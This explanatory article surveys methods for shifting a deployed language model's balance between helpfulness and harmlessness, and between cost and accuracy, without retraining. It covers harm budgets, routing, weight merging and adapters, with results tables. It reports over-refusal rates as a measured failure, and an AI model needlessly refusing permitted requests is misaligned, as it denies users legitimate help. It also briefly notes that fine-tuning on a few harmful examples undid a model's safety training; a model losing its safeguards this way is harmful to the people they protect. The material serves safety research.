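# Balancing helpfulness against harmlessness and cost against accuracy in deployed language models without retraining

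## Operating points, frontiers and budgets

A large language model writes text one token (a short word or a piece of a longer one) at a time, using billions of numbers, called weights, that its developer sets during training and then mostly leaves alone. Training largely determines how readily the model helps with a risky request, and the choice of model largely determines what an answer costs, so a company that builds a product on the model starts with both already set. Researchers have developed ways to adjust the balance between helpfulness and harmlessness, and between cost and accuracy, without retraining the model. A few of these methods carry a statistical guarantee about how much harm or error the adjustment can allow.

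A company might run a single model behind two products, a homework tutor for children and an assistant for hospital staff, and pay a fee for every request. *Claude's Constitution*, in which the AI developer Anthropic sets out how its Claude models should behave, calls such a company an operator. In one of its examples, a user who claims to be a nurse asks about medications and potential overdoses. If the operator has told the model that it works with intensive-care teams, the model should answer more readily. If the operator has warned that users may be emotionally vulnerable, the model should probably decline. The same question therefore needs different answers in the two products. The operator could also save money, since most of the tutor's traffic is fractions and spelling, which a much cheaper model could handle.

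### Measuring the two failures

Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) gave early working definitions of helpfulness and harmlessness in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*. A helpful assistant clearly attempts to do the task or answer the question, concisely and efficiently, as long as this does no harm. A harmless assistant avoids being offensive or discriminatory and politely refuses to help with dangerous acts. They expected the two goals to conflict. They also held that what counts as harm varies with the user, culture and setting, and that whoever deploys the system must take responsibility for the definition.

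To compare models, one needs rates. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, measured two of them on 21 models with downloadable weights. The first is over-refusal, the share of harmless requests that a model refuses. The other is harmful compliance, the share of harmful requests that it answers with unsafe content. These are five of their models on OR-Bench, a test built around harmless requests that look dangerous:

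| Model | Over-refusal | Harmful compliance |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.26% | 29.71% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.80% | 0.16% |
| Falcon-3-7B | 9.47% | 0.00% |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.12% | 0.30% |
| Airavata-7B | 40.70% | 11.70% |

Each row is an operating point, the pair of values that a system achieves on the two metrics at a given setting. The primary metric is the one the operator wants to improve (here helpfulness, which over-refusal reduces), and the guardrail metric is the one that must stay within a limit (here harmful compliance). The frontier is the set of operating points where improving one metric means worsening the other. Among these five models, DeepSeek, Qwen and Falcon lie on the frontier. Llama-3-8B does not, because Qwen does better on both metrics, and neither does Airavata, which does poorly on both.

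The frontier can be very uneven. Moving from DeepSeek to Qwen raises over-refusal by about half a percentage point and cuts harmful compliance by nearly 30 points. Moving on to Falcon raises over-refusal by almost nine more points and cuts harmful compliance by only 0.16. Al Hasan and Biswas had two other language models judge the answers, and their verdicts agreed well on refusals but differed substantially on harmful compliance (the right-hand column). The limit is therefore set on the less reliable measurement.

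Across all 21 models, the two rates had almost no correlation (r = −0.03). But this comparison mixes good and bad training from different developers, which could hide a trade-off within a single model. An operator has one model and wants to know what happens when someone adjusts it in one direction.

Developers usually shift the balance between helpfulness and harmlessness by fine-tuning on preferences. People compare pairs of answers, and developers use these comparisons to train a separate reward model to predict which answer people would prefer. They then train the language model further to produce answers that score well. A cost model is trained in the same way as a reward model, but on judgements of which answer is more harmful. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) found that a model trained for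 helpfulness alone was far easier to provoke into harmful answers than one trained for both.

Plaut (2026), in *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, tested the trade-off more directly by fine-tuning four open models on simulated tool-use tasks for safety, for helpfulness, for one and then the other, and for both together. The results fell close to a single line (R² = 0.77) along which safer models were less helpful, and training for both together only produced another point on that line. However, the training data contained behaviour that scored well on both, such as gathering information first and then offering the user clear options. Better combinations of safety and helpfulness than this kind of training produced may therefore be possible.

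### Stating a budget

Both of the operator's problems have the same form. Write *s* for whatever setting the operator can change, *U* for the utility of an answer on the primary metric, and *L* for its loss on the guardrail metric. The operator wants

$$\max_{s}\ \mathbb{E}[U(s)] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[L(s)] \le \alpha ,$$

where E is an average over incoming requests and α is the budget, the largest average loss that the operator accepts. For the tutor, *L* might be 1 for a harmful answer and 0 otherwise, with α = 0.02. The hospital might accept 0.06, or keep 0.02 and count fewer answers as harmful. These are separate decisions, and both belong to the operator.

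For cost against accuracy, the primary metric is cost, so *U* is minus the price of the answer. The guardrail is accuracy, so the loss *L* is 1 when the expensive model would have been right but the system's answer is wrong. *Conformal Arbitrage* (Overman and Bayati, 2025), a method for routing between two models under a budget, uses this arrangement. There, setting α = 0.10 means that accuracy may fall at most ten percentage points below that of always using the stronger model. *A Unified Approach to Routing and Cascading for LLMs* (Dekoninck, Baader and Vechev, 2024) reverses the roles and maximises quality subject to a cap on total spending. There can also be more than one guardrail. *Safety as a Budget* (Han, 2026) trains a model under one limit on harmful assistance and another on over-refusal.

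The older and still common alternative is a weighted sum. The operator, or more often the developer, picks a price of harm λ and maximises

$$\mathbb{E}[U(s)] - \lambda\, \mathbb{E}[L(s)] .$$

λ has no meaning outside the formula, and nobody running a hospital knows whether the weight on harm should be 2 or 4. Suppose they try 2 and find harmful answers on 5% of requests. They try 4 and get 1%, but with many needless refusals, so they try 3. They have to measure the system after each guess, and if the weight is part of the training reward, each guess also requires a training run. Han describes current practice in much the same way, and points out that operators state their requirements as rates to begin with.

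An operator who sets a budget still needs a weight, but a procedure can find it. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, sample several answers to each prompt and keep the one with the highest reward minus λ times cost, where λ is the weight. The expected cost of their optimal policy never rises as λ increases, so a simple search on a small set of prompts finds the value at which that cost just meets the budget. In their tests on two 3-billion-parameter models, smaller values of λ exceeded the budget, and larger ones met it but reduced helpfulness more than necessary. Economists would call the value the search finds a shadow price, meaning the helpfulness the operator would gain per unit of extra budget.

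A budget constrains an average, so a system can meet α = 0.02 while being nearly perfect on most topics and very poor on one. The average is also calculated from a scorer's estimates, which may be inaccurate. In Han's experiments, an off-the-shelf scorer gave an average refusal probability of 0.18 on harmless prompts, while the rate based on labels was 0.02. With a budget of 0.10, the limit therefore appeared to be exceeded when it was not, and training worked to reduce refusals that were already rare.

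### The random-mixing line

With two models, the operator can also choose which one answers. A router picks a model for each request. A cascade tries models in order and stops at the first acceptable answer. Dekoninck and colleagues treat a cascade as a sequence of routing decisions, but the costs differ. The operator pays for only one answer per request with a router that reads just the prompt, whereas a cascade always requires paying for the cheap model, and for the expensive one too whenever the first answer is rejected.

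The simplest router flips a weighted coin. Take invented numbers: a cheap model costs $1 per thousand requests and gets 70% right, and a strong one costs $11 and gets 90% right. Send a random share *p* of requests to the strong model, and on average

$$\text{cost} = 1 + 10p, \qquad \text{accuracy} = 70 + 20p .$$

At *p* = 0.5, the operator pays $6 and gets 80% accuracy. Varying *p* from 0 to 1 moves the operating point along the straight line between the two models, and the operator can choose any point on it. An operator willing to accept accuracy five points below the strong model's needs 85%, which requires *p* = 0.75 and costs $8.50.

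Choosing between the models by coin flip takes no training, no data beyond the two averages and no information about individual requests, so a method that does no better has added nothing. Suppose a router reaches 85% accuracy by sending a well-chosen 40% of requests to the strong model. It costs $5.00, while the coin flip costs $8.50 for the same accuracy. A cascade that passes on the same 40% costs $5.40, because it also pays for the cheap model's answers to those requests. The coin flip reaches only 78.8% at that price, so the cascade is also much better. If the strong model is right whenever the cheap one is, the best any router could do is reach 90% for $3.00, by sending the strong model only the 20% of requests that it gets right and the cheap one gets wrong.

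*Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (2026) uses a baseline in which the small model answers every query and a random subset then goes to the large model. With the numbers above, this baseline reaches 78% accuracy for $5.40, which is slightly worse than choosing between the models by coin flip. The comparison therefore makes the method under test look slightly better than it should.

Mixing also changes which models are worth having. A third model that costs $6 and has 78% accuracy would be on the frontier of single models, by the definition above, because neither of the others beats it on both metrics. But choosing between the other two with a fair coin gives 80% for the same $6. A weighted sum would never select the third model either, because the strong model scores highest if the operator values a dollar at less than two points of accuracy, and the cheap one scores highest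 if the operator values it at more. In *RouterBench*, Hu, Bieker and colleagues (2024) made comparison with mixing the standard test for routers. They draw the best line, or chain of lines, that mixing can reach from all available models, and count a router as significant only if it rises above that.

In theory, the same method works for harm. Suppose a permissive model gives useful answers to 90% of requests and harmful ones to 8%, while a strict model gives useful answers to 60% and harmful ones to none. The tutor's harm budget of 2% allows a quarter of requests to go to the permissive model, which yields 67.5% useful answers. The hospital's budget of 6% allows three quarters, which yields 82.5%. But random routing is flawed here because a child who asks the tutor the same question ten times has a 94% chance of reaching the permissive model at least once.

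The line is hard for a router to beat. Wang, White and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic LLM Routers are Often Misguided*, ran six commercial routers in 14 settings on 800 questions from 17 benchmarks, and compared each with a coin flip between Gemini 3.7 Flash and Opus 5 at the same cost. None did better than the coin. The shortfalls ran from 1.0 to 10.5 percentage points, and only the smallest was within statistical noise. No router beat the coin even when the coin was restricted to models that the router could also use. The choice of models explains much of this. Gemini 3.7 Flash scored only 1.6 points below Opus 5 and cost 96% less, so the line between them is almost flat and a router has little room to improve on it. Wang and colleagues' own two-model router, which avoided the faults they had diagnosed in the others, only matched the coin.

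*Scout Before You Route* (2026) reports better results with a router that predicts both success and answer length from how a small model processes the prompt. At matched accuracy, it cost 23–39% less than random mixing on three test sets, 15–47% less on three more, and the same on the remaining three. However, a single model was the most accurate candidate, or within 1.6 points of it, on every test set, so an operator should probably choose the models before the routing rule.

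### Levels of access

Which methods an operator can use depends on how much of the model is within reach.

| What the operator has | What the operator can do | Methods this allows |
|---|---|---|
| The weights | Edit the model or its internal activations | Merging fine-tuned versions, scaling adapters, steering activations, and everything below |
| Token probabilities | See, and sometimes adjust, how likely each next token is | Guiding generation token by token, reading confidence from probabilities, and everything below |
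| Text through an API (a paid remote interface) | Send prompts and read answers | Instructions, filters, choosing among complete answers, random mixing, routers and cascades |

The boundary between the lower two rows matters in practice. A token-level method adds a reward score to the log-probability of each candidate token before the model chooses one, which is impossible if the provider returns only finished text. Choosing the best of several complete answers requires only more answers from the provider, but the operator must pay for all of them and supply the scorer. Similarly, some cascades read confidence from token probabilities, while Overman and Bayati ask the model to write a score between 0 and 1 for each option, so their method works with closed commercial models.

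An operator with only text access can also write instructions, which is the easiest adjustment to make. Anthropic lets operators loosen or tighten Claude's default behaviour, within its usage policies, through the system prompt, a standing message placed before the conversation. But an instruction to be careful doesn't specify how often the model should refuse, so the operator still has to measure its effect on both helpfulness and harmlessness.

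## Why training settles on one trade-off, and what changing it costs

An instruction adjusts behaviour the model learned in preference training. The formulas for this training show where the balance between helpfulness and harmlessness enters and why an operator cannot simply reset it afterwards.

### Where the balance enters

In ordinary preference training, the balance enters through the people who compare answers. The reward model *r* learns to predict their choices: if it scores one answer *d* points above another, it predicts that a share σ(*d*) of raters will prefer that answer, where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The developer then adjusts the language model's weights θ to maximise

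$$\mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) .$$

Here *x* is a prompt and *y* the model's answer. The KL term measures how far the model π<sub>θ</sub> has drifted from π<sub>ref</sub>, the version it started from, and β sets the term's weight.

No term in this formula stands for harm. Suppose raters compare two answers to the nurse's question about overdoses, one complete and one guarded, and 70% prefer the guarded one. The reward model then scores the guarded answer about 0.85 higher. If the raters were intensive-care staff and 70% preferred the complete answer, that answer would score about 0.85 higher instead. Training also exaggerates the majority view. At the formula's optimum, the odds of the guarded answer rise by a factor of exp(0.85/β), which is nearly 5,000 when β is 0.1, a common setting. Real training stops short of the optimum, but a 70–30 split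 can still produce a model that gives the guarded answer almost every time.

In *Safe RLHF* (2023), Dai, Pan and colleagues had raters judge helpfulness and harm separately, to train a reward model *R* and a cost model *C*. Training the language model then solves

$$\max_\theta\ \mathbb{E}[R(x,y)] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[C(x,y)] \le \alpha$$

by working on the equivalent problem

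$$\min_{\lambda \ge 0}\ \max_\theta\ \ \mathbb{E}[R(x,y)] - \lambda\,\big(\mathbb{E}[C(x,y)] - \alpha\big) .$$

The procedure raises λ, the weight on harm, while the average cost is above the limit α and lowers it once the average is below, so nobody has to guess λ. The developer still has to choose α, which is measured in the cost model's scores. These are positive for harmful answers and negative for harmless ones, so they can cancel out in the average. For example, nine answers at −1 and one at +5 average −0.4, which meets a limit of zero even though one answer in ten is harmful.

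Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed multi-objective direct preference optimisation (MODPO) in *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment*. It extends direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the language model on pairs of answers without a separate reward model, by making the preferred answer more likely than it was at the start. Suppose that raters found *y*⁺ more helpful than *y*⁻, and that a separate model *h* scores harmlessness. With a weight *w* on helpfulness, MODPO minimises

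$$-\,\mathbb{E}\,\log \sigma\!\left(\frac{1}{w}\left[\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+|x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^-|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-|x)} - (1-w)\big(h(x,y^+)-h(x,y^-)\big)\right]\right) .$$

At the optimum, training shifts the model towards whichever answer has the higher weighted sum, *w* times helpfulness plus (1 − *w*) times harmlessness. If one answer is 2 points more helpful than another but 3 points less harmless, its weighted sum is 1.0 higher at *w* = 0.8 and 0.5 lower at *w* = 0.5. Training therefore favours the more helpful answer at 0.8 and the more harmless one at 0.5. Each value of *w* needs a separate training run, which produces a separate model.

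The finished weights do not contain λ or *w*, so an operator cannot change one from 0.8 to 0.5 after training. Developers can give operators some control by training a model to follow instructions about how careful to be, as Anthropic does with the system prompt, but training still determines how much those instructions change the model's behavior.

### Operating points as shipped

The balance can also shift from one release to the next without the operator asking for it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, dated 1 September, compares the model with the previous release, Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic had described in July as having among the lowest over-refusal rates of any recent model. The tests used clearly harmful and clearly harmless requests in seven languages, without the extra safeguards Anthropic adds in production. Harmful compliance is 100% minus the share of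 harmful requests that got a harmless response.

| Setting | Model | Harmful compliance | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| API, no system prompt | Opus 5 | 3.66% | 0.09% |
| API, no system prompt | Fable 5.1 | 5.33% | 0% |
| Anthropic's chat application | Opus 5 | 1.46% | 0.47% |
| Anthropic's chat application | Fable 5.1 | 0.47% | 0.34% |

On the bare API, moving from Opus 5 to Fable 5.1 raised harmful compliance by nearly half and removed the last few needless refusals. In the chat application, where the system prompt includes safety instructions, Fable 5.1 did better on both metrics. An operator therefore can't tell which model is safer without testing both with its own instructions.

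Most of the gap on the API came from questions about illegal substances. In one case, Fable 5.1 declined to name a dose for injection but then described in detail how to make an injection safer. Anthropic graded strictly and flagged many such answers for their practical detail, even though they discouraged drug use. A hospital might want that answer, but a homework tutor should not give it.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 followed three weeks later. It reported a harmless-response rate again slightly below that of Opus 5, mainly because of responses about illegal substances. In November, the commentator thezvi wrote in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that the next model showed "noticeable slippage" on some harmlessness metrics, but suspected that the model was often right and the grading rubric wrong. An operator who adopted each of these releases would have had four operating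 points to measure between July and November.

### What a retraining run costs

The computing needed to retrain a small open model is affordable. In Plaut's experiments on tool-using agents, which used models of 7 to 14 billion parameters, each training configuration took about 20 GPU-hours. The total reached roughly 400 GPU-days because Plaut ran 480 configurations, covering four models, five training sequences and several other settings. An operator who wants one new balance needs far fewer runs, but must search for the right weight and repeat the search for each product and each new base model.

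Suitable training examples can be harder to find than GPUs. Plaut needed recordings of agents behaving safely, but none of the 19 open models that attempted the tasks scored well on safety, so Plaut added attempts by OpenAI's commercial models. Han started with 598 harmful requests and trained on only 120. Han's method relies on differences between several answers to the same request, so the model learns little from requests it always refuses or always complies with.

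After the training run, someone has to measure the model again. With 1,000 labelled answers, a measured harmful-compliance rate of 2% has a margin of error of about 0.9 percentage points either way, so the operator could not tell 2% from 2.5%. Every way of changing the trade-off requires this measurement, but retraining requires more of it because new weights can change behaviour that nobody meant to change. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs*, trained Llama-3.1-8B on harmless exercises in writing database queries. The model complied with 1.5% of the harmful requests in their test before this training, 28.5% after five passes over the exercises, and 45% after twenty.

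Plaut found the opposite problem. Agents trained for safety and then for helpfulness kept 84% of their safety gains, so an operator using this method to loosen an over-cautious agent would have moved it only about a sixth of the way back. When safety training came second, it erased nearly all of the earlier gain in helpfulness. The results may differ because Zhang and colleagues tested whether a model refuses harmful requests, whereas Plaut tested whether an agent handles legitimate requests with care, for instance by asking what a patient's new dosage should be instead of guessing. Either way, it is hard to predict how far a given training run will move the balance between safety and helpfulness.

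Retraining would be cheaper if a weight that worked once kept working. Zhang and colleagues tested this by tuning Llama-3.1-8B on four kinds of task: mathematics, code, summarising conversations and detecting toxic text. The training objective was to minimise

$$v\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{safety}} + (1-v)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} ,$$

where the two losses measure errors on safety examples and on the task, and *v* is the weight they varied. For each task, they looked for the range of *v* in which the model learned the task well and stayed reasonably safe. Code allowed a fairly wide range and mathematics only a narrow one, and some ranges barely overlapped. (Their formula and their description of the results disagree about whether a larger weight favours safety or the task, but the ranges differ between tasks in either case.) The damage that a task does with no safety term is a poor guide to how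 sensitive the weight will be. Twenty passes over the mathematics data raised compliance with harmful requests only to 14.5%, far less than the code data did.

Han found that weights also fail to carry over between scorers. A fixed weight of 2 on harm reduced the share of harmful answers to 8.1% with a dedicated scoring model called Jev, but to 9.7% with an open language model as the scorer. With Jev, lowering the weight from 2 to 1.42 raised the share to 12.0%, about the same as with no budget.

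### Training to a budget

Developers can specify an acceptable rate of harm instead of guessing how much weight to give it. Han fine-tuned a 2-billion-parameter model that reads both images and text, and adjusted the weight on harm after every training step, much as Safe RLHF does. The loss is the scorer's estimated probability that an answer gives real help with a harmful request, so a harm budget of 0.10 allows such help on 10% of harmful requests. Han tried three budgets, with one run for each, and had two judges label the model's answers to prompts it had not seen in training.

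| Harm budget | Harmful answers, text-only judge | Harmful answers, judge that also saw the image |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.2% | 21.0% |
| 0.20 | 12.0% | 19.7% |
| 0.10 | 7.6% | 15.0% |
| 0.05 | 6.5% | 13.7% |

The budget of 0.20 made almost no difference in the end. The penalty on harm rose to nearly 1 at first, but fell once the model met the budget and stayed at zero from step 53. Training missed the tightest budget. After 80 steps, the scorer's own estimate of harm on the training prompts was still 0.09, and the penalty was still rising. Training also missed the 0.10 budget by the stricter judge's count. A human annotator agreed more closely with the text-only judge, and Han's projection from the annotator's labels puts harm at 9.1% for that budget, just within it. But two further runs at 0.10 ended at 5.1% and 9.8%, and the second was hardly better than the 10.0% its counterpart reached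 without a budget.

The training algorithm can also stop a budget from working. Han used Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which samples several answers to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. On a harmful request, the reward is 1 − (1 + λ)*p*, where *p* is the scorer's probability of harm. Standard GRPO divides each answer's distance from the average by the spread of rewards in the group. Both are proportional to 1 + λ, so the factor cancels, and raising λ to increase the penalty for harm has no effect. With the open model as scorer, Han's runs using standard GRPO with a budget averaged 10.2% harmful answers, compared with 8.9% without a budget.

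Han then switched to a version of GRPO that preserves the effect of λ, and used a few hundred labelled answers to correct the scorer's averages, which had greatly overstated refusals. Harm fell to 4.8%. Instructing the original model to decline harmful requests reduced harm to 5.0%, but that model then refused 25% of a set of harmless requests that look risky, compared with 4% for the retrained model.

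### Improving both metrics

Training for safety does not always reduce helpfulness, and some pairs of objectives barely conflict. In Plaut's agent runs, safety and helpfulness did trade off along a line (R² = 0.77), but Plaut does not settle whether the cause was a limitation of DPO, a lack of data, a real conflict between the two goals or something else. A lack of data is a plausible cause, since Plaut had far fewer training pairs for the runs that targeted both goals together. Better combinations of the two are possible, since OpenAI's GPT-5.1 scored 2.60 out of 3 for helpfulness and 2.51 for safety on the same tasks, compared with 2.25 and 1.39 for Llama 3.1 8B before Plaut retrained it.

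Ball and Haupt (2025), in *Don't Walk the Line*, improved both metrics by training models to suit the filter they work behind. In many products, a safety classifier estimates the probability *p* that an answer is harmful and blocks the answer if *p* is above a cut-off. The classifier is least reliable near the cut-off, and training a model merely to avoid blocks tends to produce answers close to it. Ball and Haupt's method, Boundary Guidance, uses the reward

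$$R(x,y) = \begin{cases} u(x,y) + p(x,y) & \text{if } p(x,y) \ge 0.5 \\ u(x,y) - p(x,y) & \text{if } p(x,y) < 0.5 , \end{cases}$$

where *u* is a helpfulness score. An answer with *p* = 0.45 loses 0.45 points and one with *p* = 0.05 loses almost nothing, while one with *p* = 0.95 gains 0.95. Rewarding plainly harmful answers looks perverse, but the filter is very likely to catch them. It does mean that the finished model depends on its filter, and might be more dangerous without one than it was before training.

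Ball and Haupt tested four models, each behind a filter both before and after training, with GPT-4.1 as the judge:

| Model | Harmfulness score, before → after | Helpfulness score, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.27 → 0.17 | 2.13 → 2.26 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.19 → 0.04 | 2.72 → 2.75 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.07 → 0.04 | 2.63 → 2.66 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.14 → 0.03 | 2.77 → 2.71 |

Harmfulness fell in all four models. Helpfulness rose significantly for Qwen2.5-0.5B and Gemma-2-9B, and the changes in helpfulness for the other two were within statistical noise. Including the helpfulness score in the reward mattered most for the smallest model, Qwen2.5-0.5B. When Ball and Haupt removed the score, that model learned to refuse nearly everything, and its helpfulness fell to 1.40.

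Zhang and colleagues instead edit the training steps, each of which moves the model's weights in some direction. They estimate the main direction that preserves safety, which requires only one example, and remove the part of each step that opposes it. They report that this maintains performance on the task and recovers nearly all of the model's original safety.

Retraining is probably worth its cost when a model can still improve on both metrics, since adjusting a finished model mostly trades one metric for the other. In one comparison, Safe RLHF also beat methods that steer a model as it generates text.

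### What more training cannot supply

Cheaper computing will reduce these costs, but an operator who reaches a model only through an API still cannot run Safe RLHF or MODPO on it. Some providers sell fine-tuning as a service, but in the arrangement that Zhang and colleagues describe, the customer uploads examples and cannot change the loss function or the optimisation process. The customer therefore cannot specify how heavily to weigh harm or set a budget, and can only try different examples and check the results. Providers also have reason to be wary of offering more control. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier work in which fine-tuning on ten harmful examples, for less than $0.20, undid the safety training of GPT-3.5.

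If the tutor and the hospital share a single set of weights, their balances can also differ only as far as instructions allow. A company that relies on retraining must store, host and test a separate copy of the model for each, and add another whenever a product needs a new limit.

A model that meets a harm budget in training may still exceed it in use, because the constraint covers a scorer's average over the training prompts and users send other requests. Han's best models, trained with a harm budget of 0.10, gave harmful answers to 4.8% of the main test set. On HADES, a set of attacks hidden in images and not used in training, the rate was 12.8%, which was over the budget but much lower than the 28.9% from standard GRPO. An operator has to collect and label answers from its own traffic to find out which rate is closer to what its users see.

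## Merging weights and scaling adapters or steering vectors

An operator with access to a model's weights can change its balance without a new training run each time. The operator can train a few models at different balances and average their weights. Alternatively, the operator can add a fixed change to one model's weights or internal activations and scale that change by a chosen strength. The strength could be high for a homework tutor and low for a hospital assistant.

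### Averaging the weights of two models

Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarded soups*, proposed training one model per reward and averaging the results. Suppose a developer fine-tunes one copy of a model for harmlessness, which gives weights θ₁, and another copy for helpfulness, which gives θ₂. The operator picks a share *m* between 0 and 1 and runs the model with weights

$$\theta_m = (1-m)\,\theta_1 + m\,\theta_2 .$$

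Each number in the merged model is a weighted average of the corresponding numbers in its two parents. To choose the mixing weight *m*, the operator tries several values on test prompts and keeps the best. The merged model is the same size as each parent, so it costs no more to run.

The method rests on two working hypotheses. One is that merging never lowers a reward *R* below the weighted average of the parents' rewards:

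$$R(\theta_m) \ \ge\ (1-m)\,R(\theta_1) + m\,R(\theta_2) .$$

The right-hand side is what the operator would get by sending a random share *m* of requests to the second model and the rest to the first, so merging should do at least as well as this random routing. The other hypothesis is that the merged models form the frontier of what the same training procedure can produce.

Rame and colleagues tested weight merging on LLaMA-7B. For summaries of news and Reddit posts, one reward model scored completeness and the other scored factual accuracy. When the two scores were plotted against each other, the merged models lay above the straight line between the two models they were made from. They also came close to models trained separately for each balance of the two rewards, doing slightly worse on news and slightly better on Reddit. In the tests of a general assistant, however, all the reward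 models judged whether an answer was adequate, so these tests don't show how well merging works when helpfulness and harmlessness conflict.

### Why averaged weights need not average behaviour

Averaging two language models' weights approximates averaging their predictions when the weights are close together, because the output changes almost linearly between them. The approximation may not hold for weights that are further apart, since the models' layers include nonlinear steps. Fine-tuning both models from the same starting model usually keeps their weights close enough. But Rame and colleagues could prove their hypotheses only approximately and for simplified rewards, and they acknowledge that the method relies on an empirical finding.

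Lan, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Thinking Spectrum*, merged models whose weights were much further apart, to trade cost against accuracy. They combined a Qwen3 model that answers directly with its counterpart that reasons at length first. In the 4-billion-parameter pair, the parents differed by 7.9% of the size of the weights, compared with about 0.6% in two earlier successful merges.

The merged models still worked, but their accuracy on competition mathematics and their token use did not rise evenly with the reasoning model's share. Both rose slowly at first, then jumped as the share went from 0.6 to 0.7. With the 30-billion-parameter pair, most of the gain on one set of problems came between 0.60 and 0.63, while a harder set improved significantly only from about 0.69. An operator who set the share to 0.5 would get far less than half of the extra accuracy. Some merged models were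 also more accurate than the reasoning parent while using fewer tokens, so the best share may be somewhere between the two parents.

Merging can also damage skills that nobody was trying to adjust. *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* (2026) describes merging a general model that reads images with a version of it trained to predict which images people prefer. No mixture predicted preferences better than the trained version. On general questions about images, the mixtures scored below the weighted average of the two original models' scores, especially when the trained version's share was small. The hospital should therefore test a merged model on tasks that neither reward covers, such as reading a medication chart.

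### Predicting whether two objectives conflict

An operator may not need several models to merge if one model can improve on both objectives. In *Which Objectives Need a Dial?*, Tsoi and Dönmez (2026) tested whether two measurements that take little compute could predict such joint improvement before training with MODPO, which trains a separate model for each weight *w* on helpfulness.

Their conflict rate is the share of answer pairs on which the two objectives favour different answers. For the second measurement, they had the starting model answer prompts, scored each answer on both objectives, and calculated the correlation between the scores. A low conflict rate and a high correlation should mean that one model can improve on both objectives.

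They paired helpfulness with other qualities from two datasets. People scored the answers in HelpSteer, and GPT-4 scored those in UltraFeedback. They then trained models at several weights and had a reward model score their answers to 400 new prompts.

| Quality paired with helpfulness | Dataset | Correlation | Conflict rate | Weights at which both improved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | HelpSteer | 0.98 | 2.7% | All |
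| Coherence | HelpSteer | 0.91 | 6.7% | All |
| Complexity | HelpSteer | 0.10 | 20.2% | Two of five |
| Longer answers | HelpSteer | −0.16 | 22.6% | Only 0.9 |
| Shorter answers | HelpSteer | 0.16 | 77.4% | None |
| Instruction-following | UltraFeedback | 0.88 | 16.4% | None |
| Honesty | UltraFeedback | 0.85 | 18.1% | None |
| Truthfulness | UltraFeedback | 0.81 | 19.2% | None |

On HelpSteer, the measurements predicted the results well. Correctness and coherence improved with helpfulness at every weight. Brevity traded off against helpfulness. At *w* = 0.1, answers averaged 41 words and were less helpful than the starting model's, while at 0.8 they averaged 217 words and were more helpful.

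The measurements failed on UltraFeedback, where the correlations were high but every trained model scored below the starting model on the second quality at every weight. Tsoi and Dönmez traced much of this to answers that had become very long and repetitive. Average length reached about 970 words, and in the worst cases more than 95% of answers repeated some four-word sequence.

They generated the answers again from the same models, this time penalising repetition. The average answer length roughly halved on both datasets. HelpSteer scores barely moved, but UltraFeedback scores, most of which had been between 0.4 and 0.5, rose by 0.10 to 0.15. The average scores for honesty and instruction-following were now above the starting model's at every weight, as expected from the correlations, but truthfulness still fell.

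The reward model may penalize repetition, or the new answers may be better. The experiment cannot separate these explanations because the wording and content changed along with the length. An operator who saw only the original scores would have concluded that honesty and helpfulness conflict, and might have built an unnecessary system to trade one against the other.

Tsoi and Dönmez also retrained the model that scores the second quality, using only the pairs on which the objectives disagreed. For instruction-following, this moved the results towards a trade-off but did not fully produce one, so the conflict rate alone does not determine the outcome. They applied neither measurement to helpfulness and harmlessness.

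### Reaching a balance nobody trained for

For helpfulness and harmlessness, Tsoi and Dönmez instead tested how well existing models could substitute for one that hadn't been trained. They trained versions of Alpaca-7B on PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset with separate judgements of helpfulness and harm, at weights of 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1. They then tried to use these versions to approximate models at the weights in between, and trained a model directly at each of those weights for comparison.

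Suppose the operator wants *w* = 0.3. The simplest choice is the nearest trained model. Here 0.2 and 0.4 are equally near, and the study's rule picks the lower. The alternative is to merge the two neighbours, with the share set by how far the target lies between them:

$$m = \frac{0.3 - 0.2}{0.4 - 0.2} = 0.5, \qquad \Theta_{0.3} = 0.5\,\Theta_{0.2} + 0.5\,\Theta_{0.4} .$$

Θ stands for a low-rank adapter, a small add-on that developers often train instead of the full weights. The adapter leaves a layer's weight matrix *W* unchanged and adds the product of two thin matrices, *B* and *A*, so the layer uses *W* + *BA*. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, a rank-4 adapter has about 33,000 numbers, compared with nearly 17 million in *W*.

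The study averaged *B* and *A* separately, which is another reason not to expect average behaviour. If *B* and *A* were single numbers, both 1 in one adapter and both 3 in the other, the adapters would change the weight by 1 × 1 = 1 and 3 × 3 = 9, an average of 5. Averaging the factors first gives a change of 2 × 2 = 4.

The table gives the average helpfulness score (higher is better), then the average harm score (lower is better), on 700 test prompts.

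| Target weight | Trained directly | Nearest trained model | Merged neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.22 / 2.53 | −2.24 / −2.37 | −0.90 / −0.29 |
| 0.3 | 1.24 / 5.54 | 0.99 / 2.10 | 1.41 / 4.37 |
| 0.5 | 3.46 / 7.94 | 2.42 / 5.82 | 3.51 / 8.09 |
| 0.7 | 3.54 / 10.58 | 4.47 / 9.86 | 5.09 / 10.86 |
| 0.9 | 4.75 / 11.97 | 5.80 / 11.76 | 6.81 / 12.42 |

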